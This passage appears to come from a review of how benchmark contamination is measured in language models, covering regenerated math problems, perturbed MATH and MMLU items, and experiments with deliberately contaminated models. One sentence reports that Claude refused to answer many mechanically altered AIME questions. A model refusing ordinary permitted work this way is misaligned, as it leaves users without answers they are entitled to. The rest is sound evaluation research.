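- Fresh numbers: a program stores the problem as a template, with blanks for the quantities and a formula for the answer. With 45 blocks, 12 animals, 20 rings and 200 toys in all, the answer is 123.
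- Paraphrase: "Of a child's 62 toys, 31 are blocks, 8 are stuffed animals, 9 are stacking rings and the rest are bouncy balls. How many balls are there?" The answer is still 14.
- A new item to match: someone makes up an unrelated problem with the same number of steps. A shop has 3 boxes of 12 candles, sells 9 candles and finds 4 more in a drawer, which leaves 31.
- An edit that forces a different method: the balls no longer bring the total to 62 but make up a quarter of all the toys. The other 48 toys are then three quarters, so there are 64 toys and 16 balls. Subtracting from the total no longer works, because the problem doesn't give one.

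A fifth way is to use problems that appeared after a model's training cutoff, the date at which its developers stopped collecting text, because the model cannot have memorized them. Mathematics competitions supply new problems every year, and the benchmark LiveBench draws on recent sources for the same reason, as Ulurmak and Kurban note. However, one year's competition may be harder than the last, so a lower score on the newer problems could have nothing to do with memorization. A model that finished training before both competitions could serve as a reference for their difficulty. The problems also need replacing as new models are trained, since a model trained in 2026 may have seen those from a 2024 competition.

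Coding tests are harder to regenerate than arithmetic tests. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, models have to fix real bugs from public software projects, and the original fixes are public too. Changing the numbers in a bug doesn't produce a new problem, so a successor to the test has to use different bugs. If those are harder, a lower score on the successor is weak evidence that models had memorized the original. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes another approach, in which researchers use theorems from mathematical logic to generate coding problems in bulk. These problems challenged even the leading reasoning models of 2025, but they have no familiar versions to compare against, so the results don't measure how much scores drop when a problem is changed.

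### Newly written school problems

For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems designed to match GSM8K. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems with the same number of steps and made up a new one with that many steps, without help from language models. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the writer's answer, and the researchers discarded it if the answers differed. After this check and a further review, 1,375 of 2,108 drafts remained. Their answers still tended to be slightly larger than those in GSM8K, so the researchers removed another 170 problems to match the sizes.

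They also checked whether the new problems were as hard as the old ones. Nineteen people looked at sets of five problems, four old and one new, and picked out the new one 21.8 percent of the time, when guessing would give 20 percent. Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes and averaged 4.07 old ones and 4.36 new ones. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two models trained only on text from before GSM8K came out, did about equally well on both sets.

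These checks are good but not conclusive. A test with only 14 people can't rule out that the new problems take about 10 percent longer to solve. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B are suitable models for comparison, but they were so weak at arithmetic that their scores had little room to fall.

The most affected models scored about 8 points lower on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on them at almost every size, while the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic lost little or nothing. Even the models with large drops had real skill. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

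The leading models may have avoided a drop because their developers kept GSM8K out of the training data, or because the models could solve such problems anyway. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have removed GSM8K from the training data for that model alone. The second explanation also fits the size of the drop, since a model that can solve nearly every problem without memorized answers loses little when those answers no longer apply.

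If memorized text caused the drops, models that assign a higher probability to the exact wording of GSM8K should drop further. They tended to, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd, a small model trained for mathematics, had one of the largest drops, though it assigned the text a fairly low probability. It may have learned the steps of GSM8K solutions in training without learning the problems themselves. The Llemma models hardly dropped, even though their training text contained a few GSM8K problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers can also raise a score indirectly, by collecting practice problems similar to the benchmark or by releasing whichever version of a model scores best on it.

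### Fresh numbers from templates

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. Each of 25 models then took all 50 versions of the 100-question test. The table shows some of the scores, in percent, along with results for two further changes to the problems.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant statement |
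|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 8.9 | 11.2 |

Most models did worse with new names and numbers, and new numbers lowered scores more than new names did. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models imitate the reasoning steps in their training data rather than reason logically. The extra conditions, such as a discount on large bills, make the problems harder, so those scores aren't evidence of memorization. Critics mostly disputed the scores for new names and numbers.

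One objection is that the new numbers were larger. The template for the toy problem, the paper's example, allows 100 to 500 toys and 85 to 200 bouncy balls, while the original had 62 toys and 14 balls. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in this problem right 82.1 percent of the time with Apple's ranges and 86.6 percent with smaller ones. This 4.5-point difference is most of the model's overall drop of 5.9 points, though it comes from only one template. For Llama3-8b-instruct the difference was 0.8 points.

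Mirzadeh and colleagues had checked this and considered the effect too small to matter. Gemma2-9b-it got 98.9 percent of its individual calculations right on GSM8K and 98.3 percent on the new versions. But in a solution with four calculations, the chance of getting them all right falls from 95.7 to 93.4 percent, which would account for more than a quarter of the model's 7.9-point drop.

The other objection is that a drop of 5.9 points could be luck, because a score of 88 percent on 100 questions has a standard error of about 3 points. In the analysis on ICLR Blogposts, only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions, and one did significantly better. Two of those four results are doubtful, because the original paper lists the same new-version score for Gemma-7b and its fine-tuned version, although their scores on the original problems differ by 17 points. It also lists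 the same new-version score for Llama3-8b and its fine-tuned version, which differ by 13 points on the original problems.

This test was also too strict, because it treated the old and new problems as unrelated when they share the same 100 templates. A fairer comparison uses the variation among the 50 versions. Gemma2-9b-it's scores on them had a standard deviation of 3.0 points, so its original score was 2.6 standard deviations above their average, which is unlikely to be luck. Phi-3.5-mini's original score was only 1.7 standard deviations above its average.

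Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models with a method that accounts for differences in difficulty between templates. Eight had a significant change in score, when about one would be expected by chance. The new problems contained larger numbers, and after the researchers allowed for this, four of the eight changes were no longer significant. When the models wrote a short program instead of calculating in text, the size of the numbers no longer affected their scores. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B were the only models for which repeating learned patterns was the only explanation the researchers could find.

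A drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real, since 100 original questions are too few to detect a small one. Several small models probably depended on the original problems for a few points of their scores, and harder arithmetic probably caused part of the measured drop. Such disputes are hard to avoid when few researchers report uncertainty. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review which found that 16 percent of 445 articles on benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

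Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that someone who understands a problem should solve every version of it, so any variation in results between versions counts against a model. This is a fair criticism of the model's reliability, but random slips are as common on the original problem as on the new versions, so they don't show that the model had memorized the original.

### Statements that should be ignored

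Models scored lowest on problems with an added irrelevant statement. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Phi-3-mini scored 67 points lower on these problems than on the originals.

A likely cause of these drops is a habit of using every number given, which comes from ordinary school problems, where nearly every number is needed. Neither chance nor larger numbers can explain drops of this size. Forgetting the original answer doesn't explain them either, since the same models did far better when only the names and numbers changed.

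*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) offers another explanation, that many such statements are ambiguous. Apple had not released its problems, so the study had Claude Opus 4.6 write 945 new statements, of which GPT-5.5 judged only 117 truly irrelevant. It rejected, for example, a remark that three of a player's baskets had later been confirmed as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which might well change the score. With all 945 statements, the scores of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped about as much as Apple had reported. With the 117, they dropped by 0 to 2 points, which could be chance.

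The study concludes that Apple's findings no longer describe leading models, but its results for GPT-4o suggest a different interpretation. It used the version of GPT-4o that was current at the time of Apple's study, so the drop disappeared because the statements changed, not because the model improved. The filter may also have made the test too easy, because a language model judging the statements may remove those that tend to mislead language models, calling them ambiguous. Having people judge the statements would avoid this. The kiwi example seems clear enough, though even a person might wonder why it includes the small kiwis.

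### Small edits that need a new method

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models notice when a familiar method stops working. The study used 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, a set of American high-school competition problems, and 12 PhD students wrote two new versions of each. Both versions changed the text as little as possible, but the original method still worked on the "simple" version and failed on the "hard" one.

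In one original problem, three of ten people around a table are chosen at random, and the chance that they sit side by side is 1/12. In the hard version, they are chosen in order, and the second must sit next to both the first and the third. Only two of the six possible orders put the middle person second, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the hard version in half of 20 attempts. Three of its ten mistakes came from treating the new condition as the old one and answering 1/12.

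All 18 models did worse on the hard edits, by about 20 points on average. But Huang and colleagues had asked for edits that needed harder skills, so added difficulty explains part of this. Their scores allow a useful comparison, because MATH has a public training set, which developers are free to use, and a separate test set. The average drops, in points, were:

| Change | Problems from the training set | Problems from the test set |
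|---|---|---|
| Simple edit | 4.2 | 0.1 |
| Hard edit | 21.0 | 18.2 |

The test-set problems are a rough reference. Simple edits barely lowered scores on them, so the edits did not make the problems harder, and the 4.2-point drop on the training problems probably reflects lost memorization. The clearest case is MetaMath-13B, which fell from 32.3 to 7.3 percent on the training problems but rose from 5.2 to 7.8 percent on the test problems. The other models still dropped by an average of 3.0 points on the training problems.

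By the same comparison, only about 3 of the 21 points lost on hard edits came from training on the originals. The true figure may be higher, because the test set is also public and some models may have been trained on it. The other 18 points reflect both added difficulty and the misuse of familiar methods. To get a rough estimate of how often models misused familiar methods, Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong answers from each of two models. They attributed 40 percent of o1-mini's errors and 25 percent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorized methods.

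They also showed models the original problem and its solution just before the hard version. The larger models then corrected 24 to 40 percent of their earlier errors, but they made nearly as many new errors on problems they had previously solved. The chess players made a similar mistake when they saw a smothered mate and missed a shorter one. In the experiment with models, the researchers supplied the misleading solution themselves, so there is little doubt about its effect.

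### Rewording a multiple-choice test

MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. For *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) searched the web for 513 MMLU questions, nine per subject. They counted a question as contaminated if the search results contained the correct answer and more than 30 percent of the question's eight-word sequences. By this definition, 13.8 percent of the questions were contaminated, including six of the nine on philosophy and five of the nine on anatomy. A question's presence on the web does not prove that a model trained on it.

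For each of 100 other questions, GPT-4o wrote a paraphrase and an indirect version, which described people or things instead of naming them. Six models answered the originals and both rewrites.

| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Indirect version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3% | 69.8% | 68.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.1% | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 57.3% | 61.5% |
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 67.7% | 59.4% |
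| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9% | 46.9% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 33.3% | 26.0% |

The average drop was 5.1 points for paraphrases and 7.0 for indirect versions. Reddy M and Karmakar see this as evidence that MMLU scores partly reflect familiar wording. The indirect versions are harder, though, because the solver first has to work out who or what the question refers to. The paraphrases are a better test, but any mistake GPT-4o made in rewriting a question would also lower the other models' scores. GPT-4o scored 8.9 points higher on its own paraphrases.

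Some of the scores are also suspicious. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, scored barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Reddy M and Karmakar think the model has stored the content of MMLU in a compressed form, but cut-off or misread answers are a simpler explanation. The average drop for indirect versions also differs between their results by model (7.0 points) and their results by subject (11.5 points).

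The study doesn't link the drops to contamination convincingly either. Law and ethics had the largest drops, 19.8 points each, and Reddy M and Karmakar say this matches the web search. But none of the six subjects in the paraphrase test is among the 15 that the search found most contaminated. Their estimate that contamination adds 5.4 points to science and mathematics scores comes from multiplying the models' accuracy by the contamination rate and by an assumed factor of 0.4, not from a measurement. Comparing the drops on paraphrased contaminated and clean questions would test the link directly, but they left the questions from the web search out of the paraphrase test.

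In a third experiment, the models had to fill in a missing word in the question or recall a hidden wrong answer. At least one of these attempts succeeded on 72.5 percent of questions. That is weak evidence of memorization, because a well-read person could often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence.

### Newer models

The drop in accuracy on altered problems appears to have shrunk in newer models. On the 115 MATH-Perturb problems from the test set, o1-mini scored 97.4 percent after simple edits and 77.4 percent after hard ones. In *SHAPE of Thinking* (2026), Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 94.0 and 84.0 percent on the same problems. The six models in that study also changed their approach more after hard edits than after simple ones, so they were not just repeating the old method. Qwen3-8B still made nearly three times as many errors on the hard versions as on the simple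 ones, presumably in part because the hard versions are more difficult to solve.

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 mechanical changes to the text of problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Leading models mostly kept their scores, while open models lost up to 54 percent of their accuracy on average. Claude was an exception among the leading models because it refused to answer many of the altered questions, which is unrelated to mathematical ability. According to *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), the changes include ciphers and reversed text, so a model has to decode a problem before solving it. The open models' losses could therefore come from the decoding. The same paper cites a 2025 study in which the largest drop in scores from changing the numbers was 51.55 percent.

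Leading models now score so high on older tests that a large drop from memorization is hardly possible. Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026) stopped adding new models in January 2026, when Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5 all scored between 96.0 and 96.4 percent. At that level, even mistakes in the answer key matter. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) cites error rates of 5 percent for GSM8K and 6.5 percent for MMLU. If 5 percent of the answers in the old key and 1 percent in the new one are wrong, a perfect solver's score rises from 95 to 99 percent, which could hide a 4-point drop from memorization.

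Islam and colleagues generate entirely new questions from textbooks. One language model writes out the steps of a solution and then a question that needs those steps, and another model checks the result. Experts checked a random 10 percent of the questions and found errors in 3 percent of the machine learning questions they checked and in none of the finance questions. Testers can use this method to replace a benchmark often, before its questions spread across the web.

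### Learning the template

Even a drop of zero does not prove broad skill. Developers can use the same templates to generate thousands of training problems, and a model may then learn the template without memorizing any single item. Four solvers would do as follows on the versions of the toy problem:

| What the solver has learned | Original | Fresh numbers | Paraphrase | Candles | A quarter of the toys |
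|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer 14 | Right | Wrong | Probably right | Wrong | Wrong |
| To subtract everything from the total | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| The routines for common school problems | Right | Right | Right | Right | Possibly wrong |
| To work out a method | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right |

A steady score with fresh numbers rules out only the solver who remembers the answer 14. The other two solvers have learned routines, a form of pattern knowledge that may be narrow or broad. To tell them apart, a tester needs problems that don't fit the template, and ideally don't fit any template developers could have used. Apple's templates are public, so newer models may have been trained on them. Zhang and colleagues initially kept GSM1k private to prevent such training, but promised to publish it by June 2025.

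To test how well such practice transfers, Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems from 50 templates with one added condition. On problems from other templates, the model improved slightly when there was one added condition but got worse when there were two. They infer that more training data will not improve reasoning, but one small model and one kind of practice are too little evidence for that. The result does show that training on variants can raise scores on similar variants without improving performance on harder ones.

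### Rankings before and after

Regenerating a benchmark can lower models' scores considerably while barely changing their order. In MATH-Perturb, the average score fell by 20 points on the hard edits, but the rank correlation between the old and new scores was 0.97. The same seven models were at the top, and only the third and fourth changed places. Someone choosing between these models by their original scores would have chosen well, but would have overestimated their performance on unfamiliar problems.

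Rankings change more easily when scores are close. o1-preview led GPT-4o by one point on Apple's original 100 problems, but GPT-4o led by 2.2 points on the versions with new names and numbers. Both differences are small enough to be chance. In the MMLU study, GPT-4o rose from fourth to second on the paraphrases it had written itself, but all six models kept their order on the indirect versions. Reddy M and Karmakar also report that the order of models changed on MMLU-CF, a version of MMLU rebuilt to exclude contaminated questions.

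Regenerating a benchmark changes the ranking of models most when some developers have optimized for the benchmark and others have not. Zhang and colleagues tested several little-known models from near the top of a public leaderboard, and many did substantially worse on the new problems.

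## Experiments with deliberately contaminated models

Outsiders usually don't know which test questions were in a model's training text, so they can't check whether a drop in score came from memorization. In the experiments below, the researchers added the questions to the training text themselves, so they can test whether a variant reveals the contamination.

### Training with and without the test

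The basic design needs two copies of a model. One trains on ordinary text, and the other trains on the same text plus the test questions and answers. Both then take the original test and a variant. In this invented example, the clean copy drops by 2 points and the contaminated copy by 27:

| | Original | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Clean copy | 40% | 38% |
| Contaminated copy | 70% | 43% |

The clean copy is an ideal reference player because the two copies differ only in whether they saw the test. Comparing their scores also shows how much contamination helps on each version of the test, which a drop in score alone does not show. Contamination added 30 points on the original and 5 on the variant, so the variant removed only 25 of the 30 points.

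*The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025), a test of 20 ways to protect benchmarks from contamination, adds two precautions. The researchers first checked that their models had not already seen the benchmark, since earlier exposure would inflate even the "clean" score. They also contaminated the models in several ways, because a result from one training recipe may not hold for another.

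### Thousands of copies of a mathematics test

For *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained dozens of small models from scratch, with 34 million to 344 million parameters. They added between 0 and 3,162 copies of the 5,000 problems in the MATH test set to the training data and removed an equal amount of ordinary text.

Models trained on ten copies or fewer scored about as low as clean ones. At around 100 copies, scores jumped close to the maximum. Schaeffer and colleagues then reworded the problems or changed the numbers. On both variants, models trained on as many as 316 copies solved at most 2 of the 5,000 problems, no more than the clean models.

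The variants exposed all of the memorization, but this was the easiest possible case. The models could solve almost no competition problems they hadn't memorized, so the drop in their scores equalled the share they had memorized. A more capable model's score would drop less, and the model might also recognize a reworded problem, which these small models could not.

Test scores can miss lighter contamination. A single copy of the test in the training data made its text much more predictable to almost all the models but did not help them solve the problems.

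Schaeffer and colleagues also found a way to expose memorization without a variant. Temperature controls how often a language model picks something other than the most likely next token. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. One wrong token can make a model depart from a memorized solution, so long solutions are the most affected. If each token has a 99.5 percent chance of following the memorized text, the model reproduces all of a 100-token solution 61 percent of the time and all of a 400-token solution only 13 percent of the time.

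### Random numbers of copies

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained eight larger models in clean and contaminated pairs. The models had 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of text. The contaminated models' training text included questions from several benchmarks, along with book passages and invented biographies. The researchers chose at random how often each item appeared, from not at all to 256 times, so the questions included in training should be no easier on average than those left out.

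When the training text was 100 billion tokens long, a single copy raised accuracy on three of the benchmarks. The same number of copies had less effect in the longer text. Training on some of a benchmark's questions seldom improved accuracy on the rest.

WinoGrande, one of the benchmarks, consists of sentence pairs in which a small change reverses the answer. For example:

- The key would not fit the lock because the ___ was too big. (key)
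- The key would not fit the lock because the ___ was too small. (lock)

Wei and colleagues put only one sentence of each pair into the training text. The contaminated models did worse on the other sentence than on sentences from pairs they had never seen, apparently because they applied the memorized answer where it was wrong. The drop in score from the original sentence to the other one would therefore overstate how much contamination had raised the original score.

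On ELLie, a test of sentences with words left out, close variants had the opposite effect. The clean models got almost nothing right, while the contaminated models got more than half right, even on items that were never in their training text. Many items share a first sentence, and the contaminated models had seen other items that began the same way. A tester who used the unseen items as variants would find only a small drop in score and might conclude that the model had real skill, when nearly all of its score came from contamination.

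Wei and colleagues also trained models on reworded questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU. These models scored no better than chance on the original questions. They may simply have been too weak to connect the two versions, since the clean model with 8 billion parameters scored only 28 percent on MMLU after the same amount of training, and guessing gives 25. The larger model did remember details from reworded biographies, picking out a missing personal detail 89 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent after training on exact copies.

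### Altered images

When a model answers questions about pictures, a tester can change the picture instead of the words. Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, picked a new correct answer for each question and had an image generator redraw the picture to match. A road sign showing a speed limit of 35, for example, might now show 45. The question and the general layout stayed the same. People then removed any picture that made the answer unclear, leaving 440 of the 765 questions in the RealWorldQA benchmark and about a third of those in another, MMStar.

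Park and colleagues trained two open models, LLaVA and Qwen2-VL, for one to three passes over the original questions. The table shows their accuracy on MMStar before this training and after three passes with LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added parameters.

| Model | Original images | Altered images | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, clean | 37.8% | 69.3% | +31.5 |
| LLaVA, contaminated | 54.3% | 38.2% | −16.2 |
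| Qwen2-VL, clean | 62.0% | 78.2% | +16.2 |
| Qwen2-VL, contaminated | 96.0% | 63.6% | −32.3 |

The altered pictures were easier, partly because the generator tended to make the important details larger and clearer. Clean models therefore scored higher on them, and Park and colleagues could treat any drop in score as a sign of contamination. Using this rule, they detected all 12 contaminated versions of the two models on MMStar.

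The size of the drop does not reliably show how much contamination raised the score. Subtracting the clean model's change gives a corrected drop of about 48 points for both LLaVA and Qwen2-VL. But contamination added only 17 points to LLaVA's original score, compared with 34 to Qwen2-VL's. The rest of the corrected drop comes from the altered images, where the contaminated models did worse than the clean ones. The contaminated models may have kept giving the old answers, or the extra training may have damaged their ability to read pictures. The share of their wrong answers that matched the old answers would help distinguish these explanations.

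The method also detected contamination when Park and colleagues trained LLaVA on reworded questions. After three passes with LoRA, the model scored 59.1 percent on the original RealWorldQA and 38.9 percent on the altered version. The reworded questions kept the original pictures, so altering the pictures still made the memorized answers wrong. The weakest signal in these tests was a drop of about one point on MMStar, though the clean model had gained more than 30 points there.

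An easier variant does not work if the memorized answer is still correct. Park and colleagues tried an older method that makes a question easier by replacing the wrong options with answers to unrelated questions. The right answer stays the same, and scores fell in only 4 of the same 12 contaminated versions. *RustMizan* (2026), a benchmark of security flaws in Rust code, reports a similar problem. After the researchers trained three models on the test, two kinds of rewritten code reduced the inflation, but contamination still strongly affected scores on a third kind, which used Rust-specific changes.

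Park and colleagues' main results include only two clean models, too few to estimate how often the method wrongly flags a clean model. A test that flagged half of all clean models would still clear both one time in four. In another experiment, they mixed RealWorldQA into a much larger training set. The resulting model's score dropped by 1.8 points, or 8 questions out of 440, which they counted as a detection. Chance could produce a drop that small. The model's original score was also no higher than the clean model's, so even if the detection was correct, the leak had not inflated the score.

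### Memorizing puzzles and learning to solve them

In a Knights and Knaves puzzle, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Ann says, "At least one of us is a knave," and Ben says, "Ann is a knave." If Ann were a knave, her statement would be true, which is impossible. She must be a knight, so Ben is the knave. If Ann instead says, "We are both knaves," the answer is reversed. She can't be telling the truth, so she is a knave and Ben is a knight.

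Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, trained Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on up to 1,000 such puzzles at a time, with two to eight people in each. They then changed one statement, or part of one, in a way that changed the answer. Their memorization score is the share of all puzzles that a model solves in the original form but not in the changed form:

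memorization score = accuracy × (1 − share of solved puzzles that it still solves after the change).

If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and still solves 40 of those 90 after the change, its score is 0.9 × (1 − 40/90) = 0.5. The trained models scored about 0.5 on the puzzles with eight people. GPT-4o-mini solved nearly every training puzzle but failed many of the changed ones.

The same training also made the models better at new puzzles, including puzzles with more or fewer people than those they had trained on, so it would be wrong to conclude, by the usual logic, that they had memorized without gaining skill. In a larger run, GPT-4o-mini was trained on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no reasoning steps. It then solved 52 percent of new eight-person puzzles, compared with almost none without the training. Guessing would succeed once in 256 tries.

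Llama3-8B improved even when every training answer was wrong about at least one person, so it could not have improved by repeating memorized answers. Those answers were still partly right, and the model may have learned from the correct parts. GPT-4o-mini improved when no more than half of the answers were wrong, but not when all of them were.

Memorization and skill can grow together. Xie and colleagues found that Llama3-8B's memorization score rose during training, while the model also became more likely to solve changed versions of the puzzles it had solved. Suppose a model first solves 40 percent of the training puzzles and fails 80 percent of those after a change, for a score of 0.32 (0.4 × 0.8). Later it solves all of them and fails half after a change, for a score of 0.50. The score has risen, but so has the share of puzzles the model solves in both forms, from 8 to 50 percent.

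The score can also be high without any memorization. A solver who gets every puzzle right half the time, by luck or unsteady reasoning, would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The score on the training puzzles therefore has to be compared with the score on new puzzles. The trained models generally scored lower on new puzzles, so some of their failures on the changed training puzzles came from memorization.

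### Finishing a question from memory

A different kind of test for memorized text shows the model the first part of a benchmark problem and checks whether it can write the rest word for word. This test does not use variants, but researchers have measured its errors more closely. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, tried it on seven open models with 60 recent problems from the AIME mathematics competition. Most of the models could not have seen these problems, so nearly every successful completion was a false positive.

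The models completed no problems exactly when they saw the first 60 percent of the text, but completed 8.6 percent when they saw 80 percent. The rate at 80 percent was still 6.2 percent on the 2026 problems, which came out after all seven models did. At that rate, a model would appear to remember about 31 problems from a 500-problem test it had never seen. Many AIME problems end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which a model can guess from the preceding text. Counting near matches as successes also produced some false positives at 60 percent.

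The test probably also misses some contamination. An earlier study found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 percent of MATH-500 problems exactly after seeing 60 percent of each. DeepSeek trained that model further to make R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which completed only 2.6 percent. The newer model may still benefit from having seen the problems even though it can no longer recite most of them. Anand considers this consistent with a false negative but not proof of one, and recommends treating a negative result as weak evidence against contamination.

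Light exposure is hard to detect by any method. Wei and colleagues tested several methods that measure how predictable a question's text is to the model, using their contaminated model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens. Given one MMLU question the model had seen and one it had not, the best method picked the seen question 52 percent of the time if the training data contained one copy of it, 68 percent for 16 copies, and 89 percent for 64.

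### Contamination that fades and returns

The timing of exposure also matters. When Wei and colleagues put test items only in the first quarter of the training text, the finished model had not memorized them. Memorization was strongest for items in the last quarter.

The advantage from contamination can return after it has faded. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) trained four models, with 0.5 billion to 4 billion parameters, on five copies of two tests, GSM8K and the programming test MBPP. They then trained the models on about 23 billion tokens of clean text. The contaminated models' advantage over clean models jumped at first and then fell to almost nothing. It returned when Kocyigit and Yildirim trained both sets of models further on practice problems that included no test items. In nearly every comparison, the contaminated models then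 led by more than 2 points, and by as much as 4. The exact sizes of these leads are uncertain because the margins of error leave out random differences between training runs.

A variant would expose this advantage in models further trained on worked solutions, because their advantage appeared only on the contaminated tests. When the further training used reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers, a smaller advantage also appeared on GSMPlus, a set of altered GSM8K problems. If contamination added, say, 3 points to the original score and 2 to the variant score, the corrected drop would be only 1 point.

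Kocyigit and Yildirim think reinforcement learning turned some of the leaked material into real skill. If so, higher scores on the variant would correctly reflect that skill. The contaminated models also improved on HumanEval, a separate programming test, which supports this view. GSMPlus alone might be too similar to GSM8K to distinguish skill from memorization, and part of the gain could still come from familiarity with the question format.

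Later training can also defeat methods that look for traces of the test in a model's output. Anand cites a study by Wang and colleagues in which brief reinforcement learning hid contamination from such detectors. When Wang and colleagues instead trained reasoning models on test questions with written-out solutions, the detectors did little better than chance.

### From a drop to a probability

Suppose a model's score drops on a variant. How likely is it that the model had seen the original test? The answer depends on three numbers: the share of models that are contaminated (*s*), the share of contaminated models that show a drop (*d*), and the share of clean models that show one anyway (*f*). The probability is

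s × d / (s × d + (1 − s) × f).

If *s* is 20 percent, *d* is 80 percent and *f* is 10 percent, then 200 of 1,000 models are contaminated, and 160 of those show a drop. So do 80 of the 800 clean models, perhaps because the variant is slightly harder. Of the 240 models that show a drop, 160 (67 percent) are therefore contaminated. Of the 760 that show no drop, 40 (about 5 percent) are contaminated.

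| Contaminated models | Contaminated models with a drop | Clean models with a drop | Probability that a model with a drop is contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 10% | 67% |
| 5% | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| 50% | 80% | 10% | 89% |
| 20% | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| 20% | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| 20% | 80% | 2% | 91% |

Reducing the false-alarm rate from 10 to 2 percent raises the probability that a flagged model is contaminated from 67 to 91 percent. Detecting every contaminated model, with the false-alarm rate still at 10 percent, would raise it only to 71 percent. Testers can reduce false alarms by counting only large drops or by making the variant easier than the original, as Park and colleagues did.

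A second variant also helps if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. In the first row of the table, a drop on both variants would raise the probability to 94 percent. But if both variants use larger numbers, for example, the same clean models may fail both, so the second result adds little evidence.

All the rates in this example are invented. None of these experiments measured how often a variant lowers scores across a broad sample of clean and contaminated models, and nobody knows what share of commercial models was trained on a given test.

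### Small models and the largest ones

The largest models these researchers trained from scratch had 8 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens of training text. Meta trained Llama 3, a commercial model, on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many. A hundred copies of the MATH test made up about 20 percent of the training text for Schaeffer and colleagues' smallest model and 2 percent for their largest. In 15 trillion tokens, the same hundred copies would make up less than 0.001 percent. The thresholds from the small models therefore can't be applied directly to the largest commercial models.

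Model size has the opposite effect. At the same number of copies, Wei and colleagues' models with 8 billion parameters memorized more than those with 1 billion. The experiments do not show which effect is stronger in a much larger model trained on far more text.

The largest models also differ from the experimental ones in what they can do without memorized answers. Schaeffer and colleagues' models had memorized answers but no mathematical skill, and the team says its experiments cannot show how the two interact in leading models. The logic-puzzle experiments come closer because those models had both, but those researchers added the puzzles in a separate final round of training, when memorization is strongest.

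A developer could test a very large model without training a second copy by adding a randomly chosen half of a new set of questions to the training text. The difference between the model's scores on the two halves would measure how much exposure raises the score. Testing the model on variants of both halves would then show how much of that gain each kind of variant removes.
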